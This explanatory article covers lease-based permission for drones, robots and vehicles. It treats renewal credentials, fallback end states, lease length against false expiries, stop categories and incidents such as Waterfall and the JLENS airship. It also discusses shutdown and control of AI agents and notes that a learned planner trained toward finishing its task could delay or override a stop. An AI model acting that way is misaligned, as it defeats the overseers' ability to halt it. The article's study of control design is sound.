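# What autonomous vehicles and robots should do when their permission to operate is not renewed

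## Machines that need repeated permission to keep operating

Some autonomous machines may operate only while someone keeps renewing their permission. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* describes delivery drones that follow a preset flight plan at up to about 60 miles an hour, hover at roughly 25 feet, lower a parcel on a tether and fly back to a charging pad. Suppose that such a drone also had to receive a fresh authenticated message from its operator every ten seconds to stay in the air. Halfway to the customer, above a suburban street, the messages stop, although the motors, battery and navigation still work. Ten seconds and some 270 metres after the last message, the drone's permission to fly expires while it is still in the air.

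A renewal credential is an authenticated message that extends a machine's permission to operate for a limited time. That period is called a lease, and it expires if no valid renewal arrives before it ends. The fallback is what the machine does after expiry without further instruction. It finishes in an end state, a condition that the designers chose in advance, such as motors off or landed at base. Choosing the end state is harder than it looks because a moving machine has no neutral state to default to.

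Few machines in service run on leases, and the ten-second rule above is invented. Wing's actual contingency measures apply when a drone cannot complete its mission as planned. The drone returns to its base or lands slowly, aiming for trees or fields, where people and traffic are less likely. Most practical experience comes from two situations similar to expiry: lost link, where the radio connection between a machine and its operator fails for any reason, and unanswered requests for confirmation, such as when a vehicle asks a human whether it may proceed and gets no reply. Regulation is also unfinished. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight was still under federal review.

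### A stop command and a permission that lapses

People usually halt a distant machine by ordering it to stop. In 2023 a drone on the Royal Mail's service between the Orkney islands developed a technical fault over the sea. According to DroneDJ's *Skyports' Orkney interisland service for Royal Mail paused after rare drone incident* (2023), a remote monitor deployed its parachute. Deliberately ending a flight at once like this is called flight termination. The order got through, the parachute worked, and the drone came down under control. It carried no cargo and hurt nobody, and it sank.

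A machine that needs repeated permission to operate halts when the permission stops arriving. A machine that halts only when ordered to will keep running if its radio is dead or the person who should send the order is asleep. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed AI processors that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, an idea they credit to Anthony Aguirre. If the tokens expire quickly, the issuer can shut down every system that depends on them by no longer issuing them. They compare this to dangerous bacteria that biologists breed to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape the laboratory. The paper lists the proposal as a research challenge and reports no experiment on it, but does name drones and robots among the devices that secure hardware could govern.

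If a lease lasts L seconds, a machine that loses all contact can keep acting under its last permission for at most L seconds before the fallback begins. A stop command sent over a dead link provides no such limit. The limit holds only if the machine's clock runs correctly and some mechanism inside the machine enforces expiry even when the rest of the software is faulty. Replacing stop commands with leases trades the risk that a failed command leaves a machine moving when it should stop for the risk that a failed renewal stops a machine that should keep moving. Whether this is an improvement depends on the effects of stopping.

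*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a precise version of the rule for software agents. It defines "authorization continuity" as the condition that whenever the system executes a protected action, at least one lease live at that moment is valid for that action. The paper also requires a single lease to cover the whole action, because two narrow leases might otherwise combine to permit something that neither allowed.

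Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, recommends much the same for military systems. He says that before a high-stakes action, the system should wait for a limited time and abort if it has not received authorization, instead of proceeding "because no one said no". He calls this failing toward inaction.

Inaction is much harder to define for an aircraft in flight than for a strike that nobody has launched or a payment that nobody has sent, because staying aloft takes continuous thrust and switching off the motors makes the aircraft fall. Applied literally, the rule of authorization continuity would forbid a drone to land after its lease expired, since landing is also an action. The fallback therefore needs its own permission, which the issuer grants in advance and which remains valid after the lease expires.

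### Two older devices

Railways dealt with this problem long before radio control. A dead-man's handle or pedal lets a train run only while the driver keeps pressing it. If the driver faints and releases it, the brakes come on without anyone having to notice or send a command.

However, steady pressure on a pedal is weak evidence that a driver is alert. In January 2003, a train driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, in New South Wales, and the dead-man's brake failed to stop the train. It derailed on a curve at high speed, killing seven people, including the driver. The weight of an unconscious man's legs could hold the pedal in its running position. Many European trains use a stricter version, in which the driver holds the pedal for up to 30 seconds and must then briefly release it, which an unconscious driver cannot do. For the same reason, each renewal of a lease has to be a new action,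 or it shows only that someone was once in charge.

The second device is a sea mine that explodes on contact. A treaty signed at The Hague in October 1907 restricted these mines. It came into force in January 1910, according to the National Security Archive's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). Article I, in the text that the US State Department publishes, forbids unanchored mines unless their design makes them harmless within an hour of leaving their layer's control. It allows no such delay for anchored mines, which must become harmless as soon as they break loose. Torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their mark.

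The mine rule has a fixed trigger, a time limit and a known end state, though it does not involve renewing permission. It had little legal force. Article VI only required countries without such mines to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and Article VII limited the whole convention to wars in which every belligerent had joined it. A later study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, although it influenced the customary law on sea mines. The engineering is clearer, because a mine is harmless once it is inert. Stopping a train is nearly as simple, since the rails hold it upright and signals can protect the track behind it. But a drone that shuts down in flight, a car that stops in a fast lane and a two-legged robot that shuts down on a staircase are all still dangerous.

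### Why a renewal may be missing

Silence has four main causes, and they call for different things.

The issuer may have refused to renew permission, perhaps because it has found a defect in the whole fleet or because the police have closed the airspace. A refusal does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the machine. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes what an agent is capable of from the authority that current evidence justifies, and gives the example of a trading program whose operator approved it for ordinary markets. A severe disruption can remove the grounds for that approval even though the program, its tools and its credentials are unchanged. Fog could similarly remove the grounds for a drone's permission to fly.

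A hill, a broken antenna or interference may have cut the link, so that the machine doesn't receive renewals the issuer is still sending. The issuer itself may also have failed. If its server crashes, every machine that depends on it stops receiving renewals, even though none has been refused, and all their leases run out at about the same time. Or an attacker may be jamming the radio or blocking the issuer's messages, possibly to trigger a fallback the attacker already knows about.

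All of these look the same on board, because in each case no valid renewal has arrived and the lease has expired. A drone show at the Vivid Sydney festival illustrates the difficulty, although no lease was involved. ScienceAlert's *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* recounts how almost 90 drones from a swarm of about a thousand fell into Darling Harbour, reportedly because of radio interference. A receiver can register the same noise whether it is swamped by stray transmissions or by a deliberate jammer.

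By Bayes' rule, the probability of a cause, given silence, is proportional to how common that cause is multiplied by how likely it is to produce silence. Each of the four causes is certain to produce silence once it has lasted for a full lease. The second factor is therefore the same for all of them, and expiry does not change the odds between any two. If link failures were ninety-nine times as common as refusals, and nothing else ever went wrong, one expiry in a hundred would be a refusal, and it would be impossible to tell which one from the silence alone.

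Other evidence sometimes changes how likely each cause is. If other messages from the operator still arrive, a dead radio is unlikely, though a competent attacker could block only the renewals. A signed refusal from the issuer would show that permission was withheld deliberately, but it is a stop command, so it works only if it reaches the machine. Designers can use such evidence when they have it, but they still need a response for when a renewal doesn't arrive and nothing explains why. That response has to be tolerable under all four causes, including the rare one that matters most.

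### Authorized and safe are different properties

A robot can act safely without permission, so an expired lease is not by itself a sign of danger. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) illustrate this in *AuthGuard-R* with a robot ordered to carry a package from a desk to Room 101. A sign on the way lists Room 103 as the new destination. The robot can reach Room 103 without hitting anything or breaking a speed limit, but the user never approved the trip.

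The reverse case is as common. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, considers a warehouse robot whose instruction is to move to a pallet. It travels at 1.2 metres a second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. Reaction uses up 0.3 metres and braking 0.45, and a margin of 0.2 brings the stopping distance to 0.95 metres. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 metres of reliably clear floor, the robot should not make the move, however legitimate the instruction. (Or, who heads a company called STATE16, uses "authorization" for the whole check, physical safety included. The narrower sense, permission from someone entitled to give it, is the useful one for leases.)

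Chepuri and Srivastava define safety as a function of the machine's state and the proposed action, equal to one if the action is safe in that state. They define authorization as a set of permitted actions that depends on both the state and the time. When a lease expires, the set of permitted actions shrinks to the fallback, but the physical situation stays the same. Level flight above the street is as safe just after expiry as it was just before, but it is no longer permitted. The only action the drone is still authorized to take may be switching off its motors, which could kill someone below.

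### What a deterministic response is, and the four candidates

Engineers often want the fallback to be deterministic, meaning that the same trigger always leads to the same known end state, though that state may be a bad one. The path can vary. A drone that always lands at its base after its permission expires will take different routes depending on its starting position and the wind. The response can also include conditions, provided that the designers wrote them down beforehand. "Return if the battery holds enough charge, otherwise land" is deterministic if charge is part of the trigger. A planner that assesses the scene and picks whichever outcome looks best is not deterministic in this sense, even if its software contains no randomness, because nobody on the ground can say in advance where the machine will end up.

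Run-time assurance and latching help ensure that a machine responds correctly when its permission lapses. Run-time assurance pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted monitor that takes over when the machine is about to exceed a limit, so the fallback does not depend on the most complicated software aboard. Latching keeps the machine in its end state until someone deliberately clears the latch, even if permission returns. Without latching, an intermittent link could repeatedly start and stop a vehicle.

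Designers have four responses to choose from.

- The machine can make an immediate power cut, which removes drive power at once with no attempt to steer or brake under control.
- It can make a controlled stop on the spot or nearby, coming to rest under its own control before the power goes off.
- It can return to base and shut down there.
- It can carry on for a limited time under its last permission and then step down to one of the other three.

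When an automated road vehicle cannot continue its trip, the driving it does to reach a stable stopped state is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. The stopped state is called a minimal risk condition. The term means only that risk is reduced, so a vehicle in this condition may still be unsafe.

Small drones often have all four options, but not every machine does. According to Monitor.hr's *Kad dron odluči otići "na svoju ruku"*, a drone that loses its link may hover, land at once or fly home, depending on its settings, but it needs a working GPS receiver and compass to fly home. Zipline's delivery aircraft has fewer options because it cannot stop and wait in the air. The FAA's *Reevaluation of the Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) describes a fixed-wing machine that leaves from a launcher and ends its flight on a wire capture line at the base, with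 a parachute for emergencies.

When a machine has several possible responses, they conflict. A drone, for example, can cut its motors immediately or fly home, but it cannot do both. Flying home prolongs the risk the issuer meant to end if it refused renewal because the aircraft is dangerous. But if a hill blocked the signal, cutting the motors drops a sound aircraft onto the street and does needless harm. The drone receives no renewal in either case, so it cannot tell them apart, and its designers have to choose the response before it takes off.

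## How a renewal works and how long it should last

Designers who have chosen a fallback must also decide how soon it should begin. With a short lease, a machine stops soon after its issuer withdraws permission, but a brief radio gap can also trigger the fallback unnecessarily. A longer lease makes these false triggers rarer but lets a machine that has lost its permission keep moving for longer. In either case, the machine must time the lease correctly, and most of the contents of a renewal credential exist for that purpose.

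Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases to computing in 1989 with *Leases*, a paper about file servers. Computers on a network kept local copies of files, and the server needed approval from every computer holding a copy before it let anyone change the file. A crashed computer could not reply, so Gray and Cheriton put a time limit on each copy. When the lease ended, a computer had to request an extension before using its copy again, so the server never waited longer than one lease for a computer that had stopped responding. Shorter leases reduced this wait but required more extension requests. On the file system Gray and Cheriton studied, short leases came close to the best possible efficiency.

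When a file lease expires, the delay is short because the computer just asks the server again. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) uses the same idea to shut down groups of software agents. A parent program signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every few seconds. Each agent below it must attach a recent heartbeat to every request, and the service that receives the request checks the heartbeat's age with a stored public key and its own clock. Once the parent stops signing, the agents lose access without anyone contacting them. In one trial, Deochake killed the parent of five working agents. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more calls to their tools in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. The trial involved no robots, but a robot could make the same check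 on board.

### One renewal, step by step

Take the drone with the ten-second lease, and suppose that it asks for a renewal every two seconds.

1. The drone sends a request containing a random number that it has never used before, and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The issuer decides whether the drone may continue. If so, it writes a message containing the drone's identity, the permitted scope (such as an area, a height limit and a list of actions), a sequence number higher than that of any earlier renewal, an expiry ten seconds after the request, and the drone's random number.
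3. The issuer signs the message with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one, and any change to the message makes the signature invalid.
4. The drone checks the signature, the identity and the random number, and confirms that the sequence number is higher than the last one it accepted.
5. If every check succeeds, the drone stores the new sequence number and resets its timer, counting the ten seconds from the moment it sent the request. If any check fails, the old timer keeps running.

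The timer has to use a clock that cannot run backwards. A computer's ordinary clock can jump when it synchronises with a time service. If a correction set the drone's clock back by a minute, a lease due to end at 12:00:10 would last a minute too long. A monotonic clock avoids this because it only counts upwards. It begins again from zero when the computer restarts, so the drone should treat a restart as an expiry. The drone should also keep its last sequence number in permanent storage, because without it the drone could accept an old renewal as new after a restart.

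Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, built a stricter lease for a simulated 30-tonne excavator that takes its instructions through a large language model. Each lease covers one movement and contains a single-use number, the request's identity, the times of issue and expiry, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the action, the exact planned motion, the machine's measured position and the operator's rules for the job. A gateway program authenticates the lease with a secret key. Just before the excavator moves, the gateway compares the hashes, checks that the operator has not withdrawn permission and that the joints have not drifted beyond a set tolerance, and marks the lease as used.

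The team ran 552 simulated attacks on the gateway. With no checks, 504 of them produced an unauthorized movement. With every check in place, none did, and the gateway accepted all 120 legitimate requests. When the team removed one check at a time, 72 attacks succeeded without the freshness check, 48 without the check for withdrawn permission, and 48 without the link between the lease and the exact motion. A gateway that checked only authenticity, expiry and single use at the last moment let through 120 attacks. In these cases, the operator had withdrawn permission after approval, the rules or the target had been switched, or the machine's state had changed. Requiring an exact match on position was too strict, as it rejected 24 legitimate requests because of four millimetres of drift.

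A lease can therefore become unsuitable before it ends. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* is mostly about this problem. Its formal condition for authorization continuity requires each grant to list the kinds of change it can remain valid after. If the agent gains a tool, switches to another model or enters a phase of work that the list does not cover, the grant stops at once, however much time remains. A separate ceiling limits what the agent may ever do under the grant, and only the user can raise it, by issuing a new grant, however well the agent has performed. The condition sets no renewal interval, so it supplements a timer. For a drone, it would mean recording the software version in the credential and ending the lease if that version changed. It might also mean separate permission for cruising and for lowering a parcel near people, since the two carry different risks even for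 an unchanged drone.

### Late messages, replays and stalled monitors

A renewal can be delayed in a network queue. Suppose the issuer signs a ten-second renewal, discovers a defect a second later and stops signing, but the renewal takes twenty seconds to reach the drone. By then the drone's lease has expired and its fallback has begun. If the drone started a new ten-second lease when the renewal arrived, it would cancel the fallback and keep flying until thirty seconds after the issuer signed the renewal. If the drone instead counts the ten seconds from when it sent its request, the renewal has already expired when it arrives. Gray and Cheriton similarly shortened each file lease at the receiving computer by the transmission time and an allowance for clock error.

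A replayed renewal is an exact copy of a message the issuer signed, so its signature is still valid, and the machine has to check the sequence number and the random number to reject it. For places without dependable clocks, Deochake tested a rule based on sequence numbers alone, which accepts a heartbeat only if its number is higher than the last one and no more than a few steps ahead. A moving machine would still need a timer, because it has to react when no message comes.

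Old commands cause the same trouble as old renewals. In *NavGPT-3* (2026), a control system for navigating robots, each permission to move has a version number that goes up whenever the system revokes or replaces the permission. Commands must match the current version, so a waypoint queued before a pause cannot restart the robot afterwards. The system also has a latching stop, which holds the robot after an obstacle or a control timeout until it has an updated picture of its surroundings and a new permission, and someone or something has cleared the stop.

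Renewals can also continue when they should have ended. A program that signs a renewal every two seconds may keep signing after the drone's monitoring program has frozen. The drone then receives valid credentials although nothing is checking it, much as the unconscious driver's legs held down the pedal at Waterfall. To prevent this, the signing program should require a new result from the monitor, based on new observations, before each renewal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a similar loop for the machine itself, which updates its estimate of the situation at each decision point and then decides whether to continue, gather more information or replan. The survey also recommends that checks be able to return "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. If an issuer treated "unknown" as "yes", it would renew a drone's permission even when nobody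 could observe the drone.

The same failure can occur inside the machine. Software waiting for a remote model to answer may appear active, and a careless designer might let that activity extend the lease. In *AgenticJevNav* (2026), a system for robots that search for objects, waiting on the network never renews a lease. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), an operating system for robots, missing or inconsistent heartbeats between components lead to a timeout and a controlled termination. Some of its limits are implemented close to the motors, so they remain active after the software above them fails.

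Signing heartbeats in advance weakens these protections. Deochake lets a parent program do this to cover planned disconnections, but each stored heartbeat allows the agents to keep running after the parent has stopped. Deochake therefore recommends limiting the stock to a small multiple of a heartbeat's normal lifetime.

Chepuri and Srivastava authorize fallback actions separately from the mission. Ordinary mission actions fail closed, meaning they are rejected if the mission has expired, the signature is invalid, information is out of date or the checking program hits an error. A separate policy can authorize a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for human help, each under narrow conditions. The two authors also warn against a controller that accepts the planner's raw commands when the authorization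 program crashes. Such a controller would remove every limit on the machine while nobody was supervising it.

### How far a machine travels after its last renewal

Three quantities determine when the fallback begins. The lease lasts L seconds. The machine's clock may run slow, adding up to ε seconds of error. The monitor may then need up to d seconds to detect the expiry and hand over control. The longest possible time from the last renewal to the start of the fallback is

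L + ε + d

and a machine moving at speed v covers at most v × (L + ε + d) in that time.

In this illustration, a drone or car travels at 15 metres a second, and clock error and detection delay total half a second. A ten-second lease allows 10.5 seconds of movement, or 157.5 metres. A thirty-second lease allows 30.5 seconds, or 457.5 metres. Braking adds to both distances.

The clock error depends on how the machine measures the lease. Deochake puts the drift of an ordinary quartz clock at about 1.7 seconds a day, or about 0.2 milliseconds over ten seconds. A drone that times the lease from its own request can almost ignore this drift. The error matters much more if the drone compares the issuer's timestamp with its own clock, because the two clocks may disagree by any amount. In Deochake's tests, heartbeats expired after 30 seconds and the parent issued one every 10. Because the system counted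 time in whole ten-second steps, agents could keep their access for up to 40 seconds after the parent stopped issuing them. When the checking clock ran 30 seconds behind, the limit rose to 70 seconds. A clock that runs ahead shortens the lease, which can stop a machine that is working properly but never extends its permission. Gray and Cheriton described the same asymmetry for file servers.

Detection can be quick. *DynaHarness* (2026), a control framework for robots, runs a safety check 50 times a second, which adds a delay of about a fiftieth of a second. The excavator's monitor checks permission every hundredth of a second. But d also includes the time needed to prepare the fallback, which can be much longer. Heydari Shahna and colleagues compute a new stopping motion when permission ends, to keep as much soil as possible in a loaded bucket. Their bound on the delay has a separate term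 for this computation. However, in the simulations with a loaded bucket, they paused the excavator during the computation, so the results do not include soil that would have fallen in that time.

With that allowance, continued checking clearly reduced the amount of soil spilled. When the operator closed a dumping site after the excavator had started to unload there, up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil fell on the closed site if the gateway checked permission only at the start of the movement, and up to 0.33 cubic metres if it checked throughout. Freezing the excavator's commanded position spilled slightly less, at 0.24 cubic metres, and didn't require computing a stop. But when permission ended while the loaded machine was swinging, freezing took up to 6.3 seconds to settle, compared with 2.1 seconds for the computed stop, and required slightly more than the swing motor's nominal torque.

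The length of a lease should be the distance a machine can be allowed to travel without authorization, divided by its speed. *AgenticJevNav* limits its robots to 0.3 metres a second and gives them a twelve-second lease, so they can travel at most 3.6 metres on one lease. Each motor command also expires after a quarter of a second, so a robot can move at most 7.5 centimetres on a stale command. A car on a fast road would cross several junctions during the same twelve-second lease.

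### How often a sound machine would stop for nothing

Shorter leases cause more false expiries, in which a lease runs out although the issuer would have renewed it. Suppose that the radio link fails six times an hour and that the length of the outages follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four seconds. The chance that an outage lasts longer than L seconds is then e^(−L/4). For a ten-second lease, the chance is 8.2 per cent, which gives about one false expiry every two hours. For a thirty-second lease, it is about one in 1,800, which gives about one false expiry every 300 hours.

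| Lease | Longest travel before the fallback, at 15 m/s | False expiries per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 82.5 m | 1.72 | 35 minutes |
| 10 s | 157.5 m | 0.49 | 2 hours |
| 20 s | 307.5 m | 0.040 | 25 hours |
| 30 s | 457.5 m | 0.0033 | 300 hours |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from any operator's records. On these assumptions, every 9.2 seconds added to the lease makes false expiry ten times rarer but lets an unauthorized machine travel another 138 metres. In a fleet with a thousand drones in the air, ten-second leases would cause nearly 500 needless fallbacks an hour, and thirty-second leases about three.

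The calculation slightly underestimates the chance of a false expiry, because it assumes that each outage begins with a full lease remaining and that a renewal gets through as soon as the link returns. If the drone renews every two seconds and the link fails just before a renewal is due, only eight seconds of the lease remain, and the chance of a false expiry rises from 8.2 to 13.5 per cent.

A simple cost formula combines the two errors. Let the issuer refuse permission ρ times an hour, and let each second of movement after a refusal do harm h. Outages begin λ times an hour and last μ seconds on average, and each false expiry does harm c. The expected harm per hour is then roughly

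ρh(L + ε + d) + λc e^(−L/μ)

which is smallest when L = μ ln(λc / μρh).

Suppose the issuer refuses permission once in a thousand hours and the outages are as before. A ten-second lease is best only if one second of unauthorized flight does about 120 times as much harm as a needless fallback. A thirty-second lease is best if a needless fallback does as much harm as 1.2 seconds of unauthorized flight. The harm of a needless fallback depends on what the fallback is. A drone that drops out of the sky at expiry needs a longer lease than one that lands itself in a field, so designers have to choose the lease length and the end state together.

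Some actions also set a minimum length for the lease. In *DynaHarness*, a robot refuses to start an action if it lacks the resources to finish it. If that rule also covered time, a drone with a ten-second lease could never start a twenty-second parcel drop. The operator would have to lengthen the lease, make the drop safe to abandon at any point, or allow the drone to finish the drop as part of its fallback.

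### When outages cluster

The rate of one false expiry in 300 hours depends almost entirely on the exponential assumption, which makes long outages extremely rare. For a sixty-second lease, the same assumption implies one false expiry in about 62 years of continuous flight. That is not credible, because long outages are much more common in practice, such as when a phone loses its signal in a tunnel.

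Real outages often have different causes. Suppose that 95 per cent are brief interference averaging two seconds, and that 5 per cent occur behind hills or buildings and average 42 seconds. There are still six outages an hour, and they still average four seconds overall. A ten-second lease now expires falsely about 0.27 times an hour, less often than before, but a thirty-second lease expires falsely about once in seven hours instead of once in 300. Tripling the lease therefore prevents a little under half of false expiries, compared with more than 99 per cent under the exponential assumption, for the same extra 300 metres of unauthorized travel.

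Deochake's simulation has a similar weakness, because it assumes that heartbeats are lost at random. With a tenth of them lost, raising the permitted age of a heartbeat from 10 to 30 seconds reduced the share of requests wrongly denied from 1.11 to 0.15 per cent. An agent had to miss four heartbeats in a row to lose access, and the chance of that is one in ten thousand if losses are independent. If the losses came instead as a single ten-minute blackout in every hundred minutes, credentials would last for at most the first 40 seconds of each blackout, and more than 9 per cent of requests would fail.

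An outage can also affect many machines at once. If the issuer's server stops for forty seconds, a thousand drones with thirty-second leases begin their fallbacks within half a minute of each other. An hourly average for one drone would not show this. Before choosing a lease length, an operator would need records of how long each outage lasts, where it occurs and how many machines it affects, because the average duration alone is of little use.

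### Leases that depend on each other, and limits on distance

A single timer is not enough when two machines depend on each other. *Guaranteeing Proper-Temporal-Embedding Safety Rules in Wireless CPS* (Feng Tan and colleagues, 2013) studies surgery in which a laser cuts into a patient's windpipe. The laser can ignite oxygen from the ventilator, so the ventilator has to pause before the laser turns on and resume only after it turns off. The pause must also be short enough for the patient to survive. If the devices coordinate by radio, one lost message could leave the patient without air or start a fire.

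Tan and colleagues gave both devices leases. When its lease ends, the laser switches off and the ventilator restarts, whether or not any message arrives. They derived conditions on the lease lengths that ensure the laser switches off before the ventilator restarts, whichever messages are lost, and applied the design to a laser surgery system. The ventilator's end state is running, so "off" is a poor general definition of safe. The same nesting applies outside hospitals. If a drone reserves a landing pad, the reservation has to last longer than the drone's own lease and the flight down to the pad combined, or another aircraft may be there when it arrives.

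European railways limit a train's permission to move mainly by distance. Where the European Train Control System operates by radio, a control centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run to a specified point. Onboard equipment applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop there. If the radio fails, the train can continue to that point but no further, on track that the signalling system has already reserved for it.

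A separate timer measures how long the train has gone without a message. If that time exceeds a limit set by the national railway authorities, the train makes an emergency stop, brakes normally or does not react, depending on which response was preset. The specification's default is no reaction, which is defensible on a railway because the distance limit still applies, but would be reckless for a drone without a reserved route.

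A drone's authority could also have a distance limit. An authority to fly 150 metres would last ten seconds at 15 metres a second and thirty seconds at 5, so an unauthorized drone would expose the same stretch of ground at either speed. But a hovering drone would never use up its distance, and a drone that lost permission because of a defect would keep flying to the end of its authority, so the authority would need a time limit too. The European system can also put time limits on sections of a train's authority.

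India's aviation regulator tied permission to take-off in requirements that took effect in December 2018, under a scheme called "no permission, no take-off". Before a flight, the operator applied through an online platform called Digital Sky, which returned a digitally signed permission for a particular drone, area and period. Without it, the drone's software had to keep the motors from starting. Governments have rarely required a physical machine to have a cryptographic credential before it can move.

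The Drone Rules of 2021 no longer require "no permission, no take-off". They list it among the safety features that the central government may make compulsory by official notification, with at least six months for owners to comply. The government published a draft civil drone bill for comment in September 2025, so the law may change again.

Even in its original form, the Indian scheme avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is how to stop safely when permission runs out during operation. A drone on the ground is already in a stable end state, so refusing permission only prevents the flight. But headwinds can delay a drone until its fixed period of permission ends in the air, and a signature checked before take-off does nothing to bring it down safely.

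## The case for cutting power at once

Cutting power at once is the simplest fallback for a machine whose permission runs out while it is moving, because it needs only a working switch. A car that pulls over needs a map, working sensors and software that can plan and follow a path, and a drone that flies home needs a way to determine its position. This simplicity matters most when the issuer has withheld renewal because the machine's software is faulty or an intruder has altered it, since any fallback that steers may rely on the same software.

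Cutting the power also limits what can happen next. The machine still has the energy of its speed and height, but its motors cannot add more, so it cannot climb or set off for somewhere else. A power switch is also easy to test, because engineers can trigger it several hundred times and count the failures. They could never test a route planner on every street where it might be used.

The switch can also sit on a circuit that the main controller cannot reach. The stop path must not depend on a learned planner, because a planner that misjudges the situation, or that training has pushed towards finishing its task, could delay or override the stop. A separate circuit also simplifies approval, because an inspector can assess it without having to judge the planner. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510 Equipment, Systems and Installation* (2024),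 excludes artificial intelligence from its method for assessing drone systems and warns that AI may require separate evidence.

### Power that flows only while a signal lasts

An engineer can wire a stop switch in two ways. In the first, a signal turns the motors off, which works only if the power supply and the wire are intact when the stop is needed. In the second, called de-energize-to-stop, a signal keeps the motors on, and they stop when it disappears.

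A common design uses a relay, in which the motor current flows through two contacts that an energized coil holds together against a spring. If the signal stops, the wire breaks, or the coil's supply fails, the spring pulls the contacts apart and the motor loses power. To enforce a lease, a timer would power the coil until it ran out, and each valid renewal would reset the timer. The relay can still fail dangerously if its contacts weld together, so safety circuits often put two relays in series and check both.

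IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classes an immediate power cut as stop category 0. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes this category as "immediate removal of power to the machine actuators", the parts that produce movement. Stop categories 1 and 2 bring the machine to rest under control.

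The motor does not have to lose its electrical supply altogether. The current edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), added requirements for safe torque off, a function that prevents a drive from turning the motor while the drive stays connected to the supply. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* treats safe torque off as equivalent to stop category 0.

Category 0 is one of several options, and the machine's designer has to choose among them by assessing the risks. A spinning shaft can coast for some time after the power is cut, so Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns operators to keep people out of the area until the movement has ended. A fence can keep people out on a factory floor, but not around a robot on a pavement.

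Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, has one of the closest existing equivalents to a lease. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, the operator registers one or more stop endpoints, which are programs that must check in with the robot within a set time. The motors cannot start until every endpoint has registered and is checking in. If an endpoint later misses a check-in, or checks in but denies the robot authority to operate, Spot turns off its motor power. The check-in is a keep-alive signal. It doesn't grant a particular route or task, as a full renewal credential could. (Boston Dynamics also uses the word "lease", but for a program's claim to control the robot.)

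Any endpoint can stop the robot on its own, so adding endpoints makes it more likely that one of them will stop a dangerous robot. It also causes more false stops. If each of three endpoints had its own radio link and accidentally missed a check-in once every 300 hours, the robot would stop needlessly about once every 100 hours.

Boston Dynamics warns that an abrupt power cut makes the robot drop. It encourages developers to have the robot settle first where possible, or to use a separate command that sits it down gently. Changing the list of endpoints while the motors are running also cuts the power abruptly. The company kept the immediate cut for when a user needs to turn the robot off quickly, but doesn't recommend it for normal use.

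### An airship that needed batteries to come down

A stop device that needs power to act can fail without anyone noticing. In October 2015 an unmanned US Army airship, part of a missile-warning system called JLENS, broke away from its mooring in Maryland. It had been carrying a radar at about 5,200 feet on a tether that also contained its electrical wiring. No lease or radio command was involved. An automatic device should have deflated the airship once the tether broke and brought it down within two miles.

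*Missing batteries among issues that caused Army’s runaway blimp in 2015* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) sets out the investigators' account. A pitot tube, which measures air pressure, malfunctioned, and ground staff did not detect or correct the problem. The fans that should have kept the airship firm did not start, so its internal pressure fell. The airship turned side-on to the wind, gusts of up to 69 miles an hour bent its tail fins, and the extra strain broke the tether. The deflation device then did not work because nobody had installed its backup batteries.

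The airship dragged some 6,700 feet of cable for three hours, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Blimp Crashes* (2015). The cable damaged power lines and cut off electricity to 35,000 people in Pennsylvania, but nobody was hurt. The U.S. Army's *Limited Use Safety Accident Investigation Report* (2017) reports that the airship's emergency blowers, which had their own batteries, came on shortly before the tether broke. They were still running in the last pictures of the airship, so it had emergency power for its blowers but not for its deflation device.

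A de-energize-to-stop design would have used electricity from the tether to hold a spring-loaded valve shut. When the tether broke, the valve would have opened without needing a battery. But it would also have opened whenever the ground power supply failed, bringing down an airship that was still safely moored.

### How Europe tests a power cut on drones

EASA has published figures for how reliable a drone's power cut should be when the drone is out of control and a pilot or an automatic onboard system triggers the cut. The figures do not cover cuts triggered by an expired lease.

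A drone operator plans each flight inside a block of airspace called the operational volume. The strip of land around it, where a stray drone may crash, is called the ground risk buffer. The flight termination system must bring the drone down before it flies beyond the buffer, usually by cutting power to the motors. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 Containment* (2022) gives operators a simple way to show that the system is good enough.

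EASA grades drone operations from I to VI by the assurance they need. At level II, an operator may lose control of the drone less than once in 100 flight hours. EASA assumes that at most about a tenth of these events would send the drone out of the operational volume, or fewer than one in 1,000 hours. If the termination system fails less than once in 100, the drone should leave the buffer less than once in 100,000 hours:

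10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per flight hour

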